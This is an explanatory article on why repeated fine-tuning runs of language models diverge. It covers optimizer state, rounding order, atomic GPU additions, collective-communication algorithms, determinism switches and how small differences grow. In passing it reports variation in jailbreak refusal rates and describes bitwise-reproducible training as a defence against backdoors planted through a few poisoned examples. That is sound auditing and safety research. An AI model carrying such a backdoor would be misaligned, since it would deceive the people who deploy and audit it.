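# Checkpoint resumption, data order and hidden nondeterminism in fine-tuning runs

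## What is a fine-tuning run, and what counts as repeating it?

Fine-tuning, or post-training, is the further training of a language model already pretrained on a very large body of text. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A fine-tuning run starts with one model, trains it on a set of examples and produces another model. With the usual software settings on GPUs, the processors that do this work, a second run generally produces a different model, even with the same data, code and settings.

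Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with roughly a billion parameters, twice from the same starting model with the same settings. They drew 20 answers from each resulting model to each of the same prompts and used a classifier to label the refusals. The two models differed most on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals. One refused 55.6% of the time and the other 54.1%. Sampling noise accounts for part of that gap, but each percentage is based on some 24,000 answers. Another run, which used the same examples in a different order in its last stage, differed much more from the original. On a set of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, its refusal rate was 29.7%, against 37.3% for the original. Testing only one of these models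 therefore doesn't show how often a model from the next run of the same recipe would refuse.

### One training step

A fine-tuning run repeats one procedure thousands of times. In the forward pass, the program feeds a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit those examples. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on many GPUs, describes training this way.

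The usual optimizer, Adam, does not apply the gradient directly. For each parameter it stores a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. With θ for the parameters, g for the gradient and t for the step number, one update is:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The learning rate η sets the size of the update, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages are still close to zero. This correction depends on the step count t, so the optimizer state consists of m, v and t. Every update depends on earlier gradients through m and v, and the program computes each new gradient at the parameters from the last update, so a difference at one step affects all later steps.

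In the supervised stage of their recipe, Chang and colleagues trained on about 866,000 examples twice in batches of 128, or roughly 13,500 updates. For each batch, each of their eight GPUs processed two examples at a time and added up the gradients from eight of these micro-batches before the optimizer updated the weights, a technique known as gradient accumulation.

The training method determines what the examples contain and what the loss measures. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a good answer, and the loss is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Refusals are included as example answers to harmful prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Its loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model from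 the start of the stage. DPO trains on the pairs directly, whereas older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, instead of imitating fixed ones. A reward model or an automatic check scores the rollouts, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each model generates its own training text, so two reinforcement learning runs that diverge also train on different text, unlike two SFT runs, which still train on the same text after they diverge.

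### Many GPUs, many sums

A GPU carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a small program called a kernel. An operation often has several kernels, and the software may choose among them by speed. Large models also do not fit on a single GPU. Hugging Face calculates that the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 7 billion parameters take 112 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 GPU holds 80.

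Engineers split the work in several ways, often in combination. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* (Narayanan) describes data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and the GPUs combine their gradients at the end of each step. Tensor parallelism spreads a single copy of the model over several GPUs, each of which computes part of a layer. Sharding saves memory within data parallelism by having each GPU store only a share of the optimizer state, or of the gradients and parameters as well, and fetch the rest when it needs it.

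In all these layouts, GPUs add up partial results from one another, and the layout affects the order of the additions. Chang and colleagues changed the sharding of their SFT stage halfway through their project because the new setting ran about three times as fast. The data, seed and number formats stayed the same and only the order and grouping of the sums changed, but they still tested whether the resulting models behaved alike.

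### Three sources of difference

Some differences between runs come from choices the program makes at random. It makes them using a generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. In Chang and colleagues' post-training runs, the seed determined only the order of the examples. In other runs it may also determine which units dropout switches off at each step, the starting values of newly added layers, or the words the model samples in its rollouts. Researchers can keep the same seed to hold these choices fixed or change it to vary them.

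Interruptions are another source of variation between runs. Long jobs often stop before they finish because a machine fails, the cluster's owner reclaims it (preemption), or the job reaches a time limit. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state at a given step, and resume from the latest one. Lambert reproduces an account by the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, of their own post-training. A DPO sweep that needed about 18 hours stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable, and the final reinforcement learning runs lost at least one day out of roughly five. If a checkpoint lacks part of the training state, such as the averages m and v, the resumed run continues from a state that the uninterrupted run never reached.

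The last source is arithmetic. A GPU rounds after nearly every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the final digits of a long sum. That order can vary between two executions of the same program, and no seed controls it.

A common scheme divides the causes of differences between runs into two classes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible builds, follows Chen and colleagues in separating software randomness, such as shuffling and dropout, from hardware nondeterminism, such as the order in which numbers are summed. Interruptions don't fit well into either class, because resuming from a checkpoint that omits the optimizer state can change the run in the same way every time, without any randomness or hardware nondeterminism.

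The three sources also overlap in practice. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that with conventional data loaders, the number of GPUs working in parallel affects the order of the batches. A job that loses a machine and resumes on fewer GPUs can therefore get a different data order with the same seed. They add that the same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator.

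### Four standards of repetition

Whether a second run counts as a repeat depends on what has to match between the two runs. Sources define "reproducible" differently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, uses the word only for the easy kind of repetition that comes from fixing seeds, while Donaghy and colleagues use it for the strictest kind. The table lists the standards from weakest to strongest.

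| Standard | What has to agree | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | The finding, over several runs | Weights, scores and individual answers |
| Same seeded choices | Data order and all other random draws | Rounding, and whatever grows out of it |
| Run-to-run determinism | Every bit, on the same machine and software | Results on other hardware or another software version |
| Bitwise reproducibility | Every bit, on different hardware | Speed |

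A claim about a training method needs repeated runs to reach the same conclusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "reproducibility" in this sense, to mean that the experiment is traceable, its variance is known, and the result does not depend on one hidden seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety scores meet this standard, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, some of which differed only in their seed. A conclusion drawn from a single run can easily fail to meet it. Chang and colleagues compared 25 pretraining datasets by how often jailbreaks succeeded on the resulting models. When they judged two datasets by one model each, the ranking contradicted the one from six models each in 23.4% of comparisons.

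Keeping the same seeded choices is useful for controlled comparisons. A researcher testing a new learning rate can hold the data order fixed so that differences in order don't affect the comparison. Engineers do something similar when a job looks suspicious. According to *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, they routinely run the job alongside one known to be good, from the same checkpoint and seed, and compare the loss curves. The curves never match exactly, so someone has to decide whether a small gap is harmless.

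With run-to-run determinism, engineers don't have to judge whether a small difference between runs is noise or a fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a training job on about a thousand GPUs in which an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without finding the cause, which was a kernel with a timing error that corrupted a few rows of one table on rare inputs. Compared with a correct run, the loss was identical up to step 3,080 and off by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Nobody would notice a gap that small between runs that always differ a little, but it is strong evidence of a fault when the runs otherwise agree to the last bit. Likewise, if an uninterrupted run repeats exactly, a resumed run that differs from it on the same machines has lost or altered something.

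The guarantee covers runs on one machine at most, and often not all of those. AMD lists the number of GPUs, the parallel layout and the library versions among the things that have to stay constant. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which one program gave identical learning curves every time on either of two machines, but the curves differed between the machines. The machines had different GPUs, operating systems and library versions, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the difference.

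Bitwise reproducibility is for people who do not own the original machines, especially auditors. Donaghy and colleagues released a model whose pretraining steps an outsider can recompute on quite different hardware and check bit for bit against the published record. They argue that approximate checks are not enough because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, and their effect could be mistaken for rounding error. Their run was a pretraining run, but a developer who says a model was fine-tuned only on the published safety data makes the same type of claim. Meeting this standard slows computation. NVIDIA offers it for sums in one of its libraries, as a separate setting from run-to-run determinism.

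Meeting a stricter standard does not guarantee meeting the weakest one. Two bit-identical runs count as only one sample from the training recipe, so they don't show what another seed would have produced. A team could satisfy an auditor completely and still publish a finding about refusals that does not hold with another seed.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee that two runs will give identical results. Chang and colleagues started pairs of fine-tuning runs with the same model, seed and sharding, and the losses matched for two steps but differed at the third. *mlf-core* (2021), which presents a framework for deterministic machine learning, had already reported that setting every seed was necessary but not sufficient for identical results on GPUs. This is because seeds control random draws but not the choice of kernels. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) documentation describes a separate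 setting for that choice.

The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets all the seeds and can optionally turn on the determinism switch, but in a mode that only warns about nondeterministic operations. A comment in the code says the mode may not cover all of them. In this mode, according to PyTorch, the fast kernels for attention, the central operation of a language model, print one warning and then run their nondeterministic backward pass as before. A team that copied the code could therefore get a different model each time, even with every seed fixed and the switch on.

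## Why can the same seed give different numbers?

A seed fixes a run's random draws but not the order in which GPUs add numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.

### Rounding depends on grouping

Training programs hold many numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits. Every whole number up to 256 fits exactly. Between 256 and 512 only the even ones do, so the program has to round 257. That number lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero, which is 256. As a result:

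(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

In the first line, each 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 256. In the second line, the two ones are added first, and their sum is large enough to change the total. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping affects the result. It is still commutative, so a + b and b + a always have the same bits, and order can only matter when adding three or more numbers.

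A more precise format makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. In the 32-bit format fp32, which keeps 24 significant bits, the same thing happens at 16,777,216 instead of 256. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a test in a 64-bit format. The test adds 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

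GPUs usually multiply bf16 numbers but add the products in fp32, so most differences start out much smaller than the one between 256 and 258. Rounding the finished sum back to bf16 removes many of them. But if a sum lies close to the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, a difference in its last digit determines which one the program stores.

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so two runs can differ only if something changes the order.

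### Atomic additions inside one GPU

A GPU contains many processors, called streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA's A100 has 108). Each runs blocks of threads, and the blocks do not finish in a fixed order. The simplest way to combine contributions from many blocks into one total is atomic addition. The hardware lets each block add its part to the total in memory without interference from the others, but the blocks add their parts in whatever order they finish. Small timing differences, which the seed does not influence, therefore change how the additions are grouped.

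The alternative is to add the numbers in a fixed tree. NVIDIA describes both methods in a March 2026 post on CCCL, its library of basic parallel algorithms. Each thread first adds up its own numbers, then groups of threads combine their results, then whole blocks do, and finally a second kernel adds the block totals. The order of addition doesn't depend on thread timing, but it does depend on the GPU and the launch configuration, meaning how many threads and blocks the program starts. NVIDIA therefore promises identical bits only if those stay the same.

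This fixed tree is the library's default. Users can relax it to allow atomic additions, which are faster mainly for short arrays because one kernel does all the work. They can also request identical sums on different GPUs, in which case the library sorts the numbers by exponent into a fixed number of ranges, three by default, and accumulates them in a structure that does not depend on the type of GPU. This takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums. These settings apply only to reductions in CCCL and guarantee nothing about sums that a training program computes with other kernels.

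Some GPU operations give identical results on every run. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in bf16 a thousand times and got the same bits each time. A typical matrix multiplication kernel assigns each tile of the result to one block, which completes every sum in that tile by itself. When there are enough tiles to keep the GPU busy, there is no need to split a sum between blocks. The forward pass of a language model typically contains no atomic additions.

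In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for training. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually finish each sum within one block, and activation functions involve no sum across elements. Matrix multiplications can vary only if the kernel splits a single sum among several blocks, a technique called split-K, or stream-K in a variant that balances the load. Training with large batches usually provides enough other work to share among the blocks, so engineers can turn off both techniques with little loss of speed. According to *cuBLAS Library*, the manual for NVIDIA's standard matrix library, the library always combines the partial results of a split in a fixed order, so splitting does not have to cause variation.

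### The backward pass of attention

The main exception in language models is the backward pass of attention. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. In the backward pass the program needs gradients for all three. Write dSᵢⱼ for the gradient of the score between query i and key j. Then, up to a constant factor,

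dQᵢ = Σⱼ dSᵢⱼ Kⱼ

dKⱼ = Σᵢ dSᵢⱼ Qᵢ

The gradient of a query is a sum over keys, while the gradient of a key or value is a sum over queries.

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, divides the keys and values among the streaming multiprocessors. Qiang and colleagues explain that each multiprocessor can then process the queries in order and complete dK and dV for its own keys. But it computes only part of each query's dQ, because each query also interacts with keys held elsewhere. By default, the multiprocessors add their parts to dQ in memory with atomic additions. If a text has 4,096 tokens and a block covers 128 keys, each entry of dQ is the sum of up to 32 partial gradients, added in whatever order the blocks finish.

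Dividing the work by queries would cause the same problem for dK and dV, which would then need contributions from several multiprocessors. FlashAttention 3 has a deterministic mode that keeps the same division of work but makes the blocks wait to add their results in a fixed order, which slows the backward pass. Some other implementations avoid the shared sum by computing parts of the backward pass twice.

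This happens in every attention layer at every step. Two runs that start from the same model can still match at first, because the first step's loss comes from the forward pass alone and is normally identical. The gradients of that step may already differ in their last bits, and the first update carries the difference into the weights. Chang and colleagues' same-seed pairs, which diverged only at the third step, fit this pattern, though they don't prove that attention was the cause.

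Other operations besides attention have this weakness. Programs often add rows to a table at positions given by an index, and when an index occurs twice, two threads add to the same row. PyTorch's documentation gives one such operation, `index_add_`, as an example of an operation that stops with an error when the user asks for deterministic algorithms.

### Libraries that choose between algorithms

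Sums can also differ between runs that use different kernels, even if each kernel is repeatable. Matrix kernels with different tile sizes group the same numbers differently, and so do a kernel that splits a long sum into two parts and one that splits it into four.

The library normally makes this choice from the shape of the matrices. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, a system for repeatable text generation, observe that most GPU kernels keep one order of addition for a given shape and may switch to another when the shape changes. A training run that processes batches of the same shapes in the same sequence therefore gets the same choices. (When a model generates text on a busy server, the other requests in the batch change the shape, so they can change the result for an unrelated prompt.)

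One reason the same seed can give different numbers is parallel work on the GPU. A CUDA stream is a queue of GPU operations, and training programs often use several, for example to send gradients while computation continues. NVIDIA guarantees bit-identical results from cuBLAS on repeated runs, but not when several streams are active, because the library may then use a different implementation depending on which scratch memory it assigns to each stream. Giving each stream its own scratch memory restores the guarantee, as does setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to one of its two recommended values. One value uses about 24 megabytes of GPU memory, and the other may reduce speed.

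The other is autotuning, in which the software times several algorithms at the start and keeps the fastest. Timings are noisy, so if two algorithms are almost equally fast, the choice may differ between runs. PyTorch warns that this can happen even on the same machine when benchmarking is on for convolutions in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural network operations. The chosen algorithm stays in use for the rest of the process, so two runs that chose differently would each look internally consistent but disagree from the first affected operation. cuBLAS also has an experimental autotuner, and AMD turns off autotuning in two of its libraries whenever a user asks for a deterministic run.

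PyTorch also selects one of four implementations of its standard attention function at runtime. They add numbers in different orders, so PyTorch does not guarantee that their results will match bit for bit, even for the same inputs. If an upgrade or a small change in the model leads PyTorch to select a different implementation, the results of the forward pass change too, every time.

### Sums across several GPUs

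Programs mainly use two operations to sum gradients across GPUs. An all-reduce gives every GPU the complete total, while a reduce-scatter gives each GPU the total for only its own share of the parameters, which is all it needs when the run uses sharding. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, can carry out an all-reduce in several ways.

In a ring, each GPU passes data to the next. With four GPUs, the program cuts the array of gradients into four chunks. The sum for chunk 1 starts at GPU 1, which sends its numbers to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds its own and passes the result to GPU 3, which does the same. The sum for chunk 2 starts at GPU 2 at the same time, and likewise for chunks 3 and 4, so all the links stay busy. After three steps, each chunk's sum includes the numbers from every GPU. A reduce-scatter stops here. An all-reduce sends the finished chunks around the ring once more so that every GPU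 gets all of them.

A tree instead combines the contributions of several GPUs along branches and adds the subtotals at the branching points.

Suppose that for one parameter the four GPUs hold 256, 1, 1 and −256 in bf16. The exact sum is 2.

| Order of addition | Running results | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, starting at GPU 1 | 256, 256, 256, 0 | 0 |
| Ring, starting at GPU 2 | 1, 2, −254, 2 | 2 |
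| Tree, adding GPUs 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then both subtotals | 256 and −255 | 1 |

Starting the ring at GPU 3 or GPU 4 also gives 2. So with a ring, the same four numbers add up to 0 if the parameter is in the first quarter of the array and to 2 anywhere else. The same mechanism affects real gradients, but they rarely cancel this neatly, and the differences are usually confined to the last digits.

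NVIDIA's 2019 slides *Determinism in Deep Learning* describe a recipe that made training repeatable on one GPU and, with no extra effort, on two, but failed on more than two. The training used Horovod, a library for distributed training, with a ring all-reduce. With two GPUs, the sum is always the same because a + b equals b + a. A plausible cause of the failure with more than two is that Horovod packs small gradient arrays into a common buffer as they become ready. A slight change in timing can then put a gradient in a different chunk, where its sum starts at a different GPU and so adds the values in a different order.

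The order of the GPUs in the ring can also change. According to a reply in a PyTorch forum thread, *Why changing the backends of ddp from NCCL to GLOO*, results may vary slightly between runs with NVIDIA's NCCL if the network, the topology or the ring configuration changes. A job that restarts on other machines in the same cluster could get a different ring even if its settings stay the same. Results can also vary with Huawei's communication library, because its switch for deterministic reductions is off by default, although some configurations on one of its newer products always add deterministically.

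### Settings that change the sum every time

Several ordinary settings change how the gradient sum is grouped, even if every kernel and communication step repeats exactly. Changing one of them gives a different but repeatable result, so these settings can't be the reason two identical launches differ. They matter when someone repeats a run on whatever machines are available.

The simplest example is a change in the number of GPUs. With two GPUs instead of four, the first might handle the examples that produced 256 and 1, and the second those that produced 1 and −256. Each GPU adds its own pair first, and the total comes to 1, as in the tree above. With tensor parallelism, the number of GPUs also affects the sums in the forward pass.

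The sharding setting determines whether the GPUs use an all-reduce or a reduce-scatter, and how the program splits the gradients. Either can change which GPU a parameter's gradient sum starts from.

Micro-batch size is a less obvious cause. Chang and colleagues could have reached their batch of 128 with four micro-batches of four examples instead of eight micro-batches of two. For each micro-batch, a matrix multiplication computes the gradient of a weight matrix by summing over all the tokens, and the program then adds these sums together. With larger micro-batches, more of the additions happen inside the kernels and fewer happen between them. The matrices also have a different shape, so the library may select a different kernel.

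Changing the micro-batch size can slightly change the training objective as well as the rounding. Some programs average the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then average those averages. If one micro-batch contains 10 tokens and another 90, each token in the shorter one counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one. Regrouping the examples changes these weights, and therefore the objective, even in exact arithmetic.

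The precision of gradient accumulation determines how much the grouping matters. Take eight micro-batches, one with a gradient of 256 and seven with a gradient of 1. In fp32 the total is 263 in any order. In bf16 it is 256 if the large gradient comes first, because each 1 is rounded away, and 264 if it comes last. Adding in fp32 makes such rounding errors much smaller for gradients of similar size. A repeat run with a different accumulation precision will not match the original, even if everything else is the same.

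### What a seed leaves out

Some unexplained differences come from random draws, because a run can use several random number generators, and seeding one does not necessarily seed the others. PyTorch's seeding command covers its own generators on the CPU and the GPU. Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate ones, and programs can create additional NumPy generators that NumPy's global seed does not affect. The worker processes that load data also need their own seeds. These sources are worth ruling out before looking for a cause in the arithmetic.

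The same seed can also give different numbers when the hardware or software changes. NVIDIA's reproducibility guarantee for cuBLAS holds only within one toolkit version and for GPUs with the same architecture and number of streaming multiprocessors, which can differ between products of the same generation. For a related matrix library, NVIDIA warns that the bits may also change with the number of threads or the matrix's memory layout. PyTorch doesn't guarantee reproducible results across releases, or even across individual commits. Changing the driver can also change the results, because the driver compiles some kernels for the installed GPU when a program loads them, and a new version may order the instructions differently.

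The same seed may give different numbers even on two GPUs of the same model. In a PyTorch forum post, *Is VBIOS version significant to report for reproducibility?*, a user describes training the same model on several machines with RTX 3090 cards and getting one of two results, depending on the card's firmware version. The user's RTX 4090 machines also had two firmware versions, but all gave the same result. This is one user's report, and cards with different firmware may differ in other ways, so the firmware may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, using the same seed and GPU model did not guarantee the same result.

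Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, distinguish the effects of unordered atomic additions from those of a changed environment, such as a different GPU or library version. Unordered atomic additions can change the result even when nothing else has changed. A changed environment can produce a new result that then repeats on every run. Running a job twice on the same machine therefore reveals differences from atomic additions, but it can't show whether the next library upgrade will change the outcome.

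### What the switches control

Making a training run deterministic takes several settings, because its kernels come from several libraries and each library has its own. The table lists the settings that matter most for language models on NVIDIA GPUs.

| Setting | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch: `use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Selects deterministic versions of PyTorch's operations, or stops with an error where it knows of none | Kernels from outside PyTorch, sums across GPUs, other releases and hardware |
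| PyTorch: `cudnn.benchmark = False` | Stops cuDNN from choosing convolution algorithms by timing them | The chosen algorithm may itself use unordered sums |
| cuBLAS: `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` | Keeps matrix multiplications repeatable when several streams are active | Other toolkit versions, architectures and numbers of multiprocessors |
| NCCL: `NCCL_ALGO` | Fixes the communication algorithm, such as ring or tree | The number of GPUs, their order and the layout of the gradients |
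| Transformer Engine: `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Forbids nondeterministic kernels in this NVIDIA library of model layers | Everything outside the library |
| Megatron: deterministic mode | Requires deterministic options throughout this framework for training large models | Kernels written for one particular model |

When PyTorch's main determinism switch is set to raise errors, PyTorch uses the deterministic backward pass in two of its fast attention implementations and disables a third, which comes from cuDNN. The switch also fills newly reserved memory with a known value. Otherwise, a faulty program that reads memory before writing to it would pick up whatever the previous operation left there, which could vary from run to run.

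The warning mode leaves attention nondeterministic, but a training tool can prevent this. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, part of the manual for its TAO training toolkit, describes a deterministic mode that uses the warning setting but also disables the fast attention kernels and forces a plain one whose backward pass is deterministic. Other operations that lack a deterministic version still run, including one for resizing images that several TAO models need, so users have to read the warnings to find out whether a run was deterministic.

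Reproducibility in Megatron also depends on settings outside Megatron itself. NVIDIA's companion library, Megatron Bridge, sets the required options in the model's configuration. It also turns off the overlap of communication with computation in tensor parallelism, because that overlap uses nondeterministic communication. It doesn't select the attention kernel, and the user or the program that launches the job has to set the environment variables for NCCL, Transformer Engine and cuBLAS. AMD's version checks several such variables at startup and stops if any are wrong, which is sensible because forgetting one would otherwise produce no visible symptom.

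Developers disagree about which NCCL algorithm to use for deterministic runs. NVIDIA and AMD both prescribe the ring algorithm, but in April 2026 a developer of TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for training large models, replaced it with the tree algorithm because the ring was "not deterministic" (wwwjn, 2026, *Fix batch invariant mode*). Asked why the ring had looked fine before, the developer replied that earlier tests had used tensor parallelism over two GPUs in a single machine. Those tests could not have detected the problem, because two numbers have the same sum in either order.

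The two recommendations may serve different purposes. TorchTitan's developers wanted the training program and the text generator to compute identical forward passes even when their batch sizes differ. With a ring, changing the batch size moves numbers to other chunks, which changes their sums. Gond and colleagues list the ring all-reduce as sensitive to batch size and position, and the tree as sensitive to neither under certain NCCL settings. A repeated fine-tuning run has the same batch sizes as the original, so a ring should give the same sums if the gradients also sit in the same places and the ring has the same order. TorchTitan also fixes the number of parallel channels and the communication protocol, because either might change the order of addition. The NVIDIA and AMD recipes don't mention these settings.

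According to wwwjn, however, NCCL can carry out a reduce-scatter only with a ring, not a tree, and nobody had checked whether that ring gives identical bits across several machines. A reviewer pointed out that sharded training needs reduce-scatter too. The developer answered that it affects only the backward pass, while the test compared forward passes. Another developer added that the backward pass could never be independent of batch size anyway, because it sums over the batch. Those answers are reasonable for a project about matching forward passes, but a team that wants to repeat a sharded fine-tuning run still doesn't know whether the gradient sum, which is used to update the weights, is reproducible.

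New models bring new kernels that the existing deterministic switches don't cover. AMD tested its training software on a small version of DeepSeek-V4, a recent open model, by comparing the printed losses of two runs. With both switches on, the model still used its own specialized kernels, and two groups of them were not repeatable in the backward pass only. These were the attention kernels, whose fast versions use atomic additions, and the kernels for the model's hyper-connections, which carry information between layers.

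AMD found that the remaining special kernels were repeatable when it turned them on one at a time, but it did not test them in combination. Its recommended configuration therefore turns all of them off, and an automatic test fails whenever a developer adds a new one without putting it on the list. The configuration also replaces fast attention with a plain version that stores the score for every pair of tokens. Its memory use grows with the square of the text length, so the configuration works only for short texts, and AMD recommends it for checking correctness rather than for training.

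## How does a rounding difference become a different model?

Once rounding has left two runs with slightly different weights, every further update changes the gap between them. Whether the gap grows or shrinks away depends mainly on the curvature of the loss around those weights.

### A formula for the gap

Suppose two runs use plain gradient descent, which subtracts η times the gradient at each step, and process the same batches. Let δₜ be the difference between their weights at step t. While it is small, their gradients differ by about Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the resulting recursion:

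δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) δₜ

In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. The gap shrinks when h is between 0 and 2/η, and it grows when h is negative or above 2/η. Negative curvature is like the top of a ridge, where two balls released side by side can roll down opposite slopes. When curvature is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the gap at every step, while a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5. If that lasted for 40 steps, a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ would grow to about 10⁻³.

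With Adam, the running averages m and v also carry the gap forward. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, work out the recursion for AdamW, a common variant. Leaving out its weight decay, and writing u for the update before multiplication by the learning rate, it is:

δgₜ ≈ Hₜ δθₜ₋₁

δmₜ = β₁ δmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) δgₜ

δvₜ ≈ β₂ δvₜ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂) gₜ δgₜ

δθₜ = δθₜ₋₁ − η δuₜ

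The term δuₜ depends on the gaps in m and v, so a difference in the averages alone is enough to separate the weights at the next step. Adam can also enlarge a rounding difference immediately. At the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so the update is almost exactly η times the sign of the gradient. If rounding flips the sign of a gradient that is close to zero but still well above ε in magnitude, the two runs each move that weight by about η, in opposite directions.

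These formulas hold only while the gap is small. Later the two runs reach parts of the loss surface with different curvature, their updates have little in common, and the gap levels off. Measurements of the early phase disagree. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa found clear exponential growth for about 30 epochs (passes through the data) in a simple feed-forward network. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in an image classifier. The gap may have levelled off very early, since the curves for small and large initial differences nearly coincided, but Kwok and colleagues leave the explanation open.

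### One changed bit

In a classic experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) deterministically trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then trained it again after changing one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch, the two models' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74%. After three, they were 30.85% and 41.27%. When training ended after 500 epochs, both models scored about 90%.

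They then repeated training 100 times for each source of variation while holding the others fixed.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Nondeterministic cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

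Any one of the sources produces nearly as much variation as all of them together, so fixing every seed but leaving the kernels nondeterministic would have reduced the variation very little in these experiments. A small recurrent language model behaved the same way. Linear models, by contrast, stayed close throughout training after a one-bit change and ended with identical test predictions. The recursion explains this, because a linear model's loss has no negative curvature and a suitable learning rate keeps ηh below 2. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

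Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short runs, altering the weight caused 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for a new seed, so the amplification takes time. Fine-tuning runs are usually short and don't start from random weights, so these numbers can't be assumed to apply to them.

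### When a small change matters

Kwok and colleagues measured how sensitivity to small perturbations changes during training. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, slightly perturbed one copy, and then trained both copies deterministically on the same batches. Without a perturbation, the copies stayed identical to the last bit. After training, the researchers computed the loss barrier, which is the most that the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. A barrier of zero suggests that both models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

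For an image classifier trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% of the network's initial scale still produced a barrier. Training was steadier with a wider and shallower network or a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly at the start, and less steady with Adam. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of batch size and weight decay.

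Summers and Dinneen had reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, allowed random variation only after that, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. But their variation continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights once. The studies also used different measures, and two models in the same basin can still disagree on individual images.

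Two fine-tuned models can be far apart in weight space and still be in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues took an image network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10. After a tiny perturbation near the start, the copies ended 39.4 units apart, and after one a thousand times larger, they ended 40.4 units apart. The small difference had grown as far as it could, but the barrier between the copies was zero in both cases.

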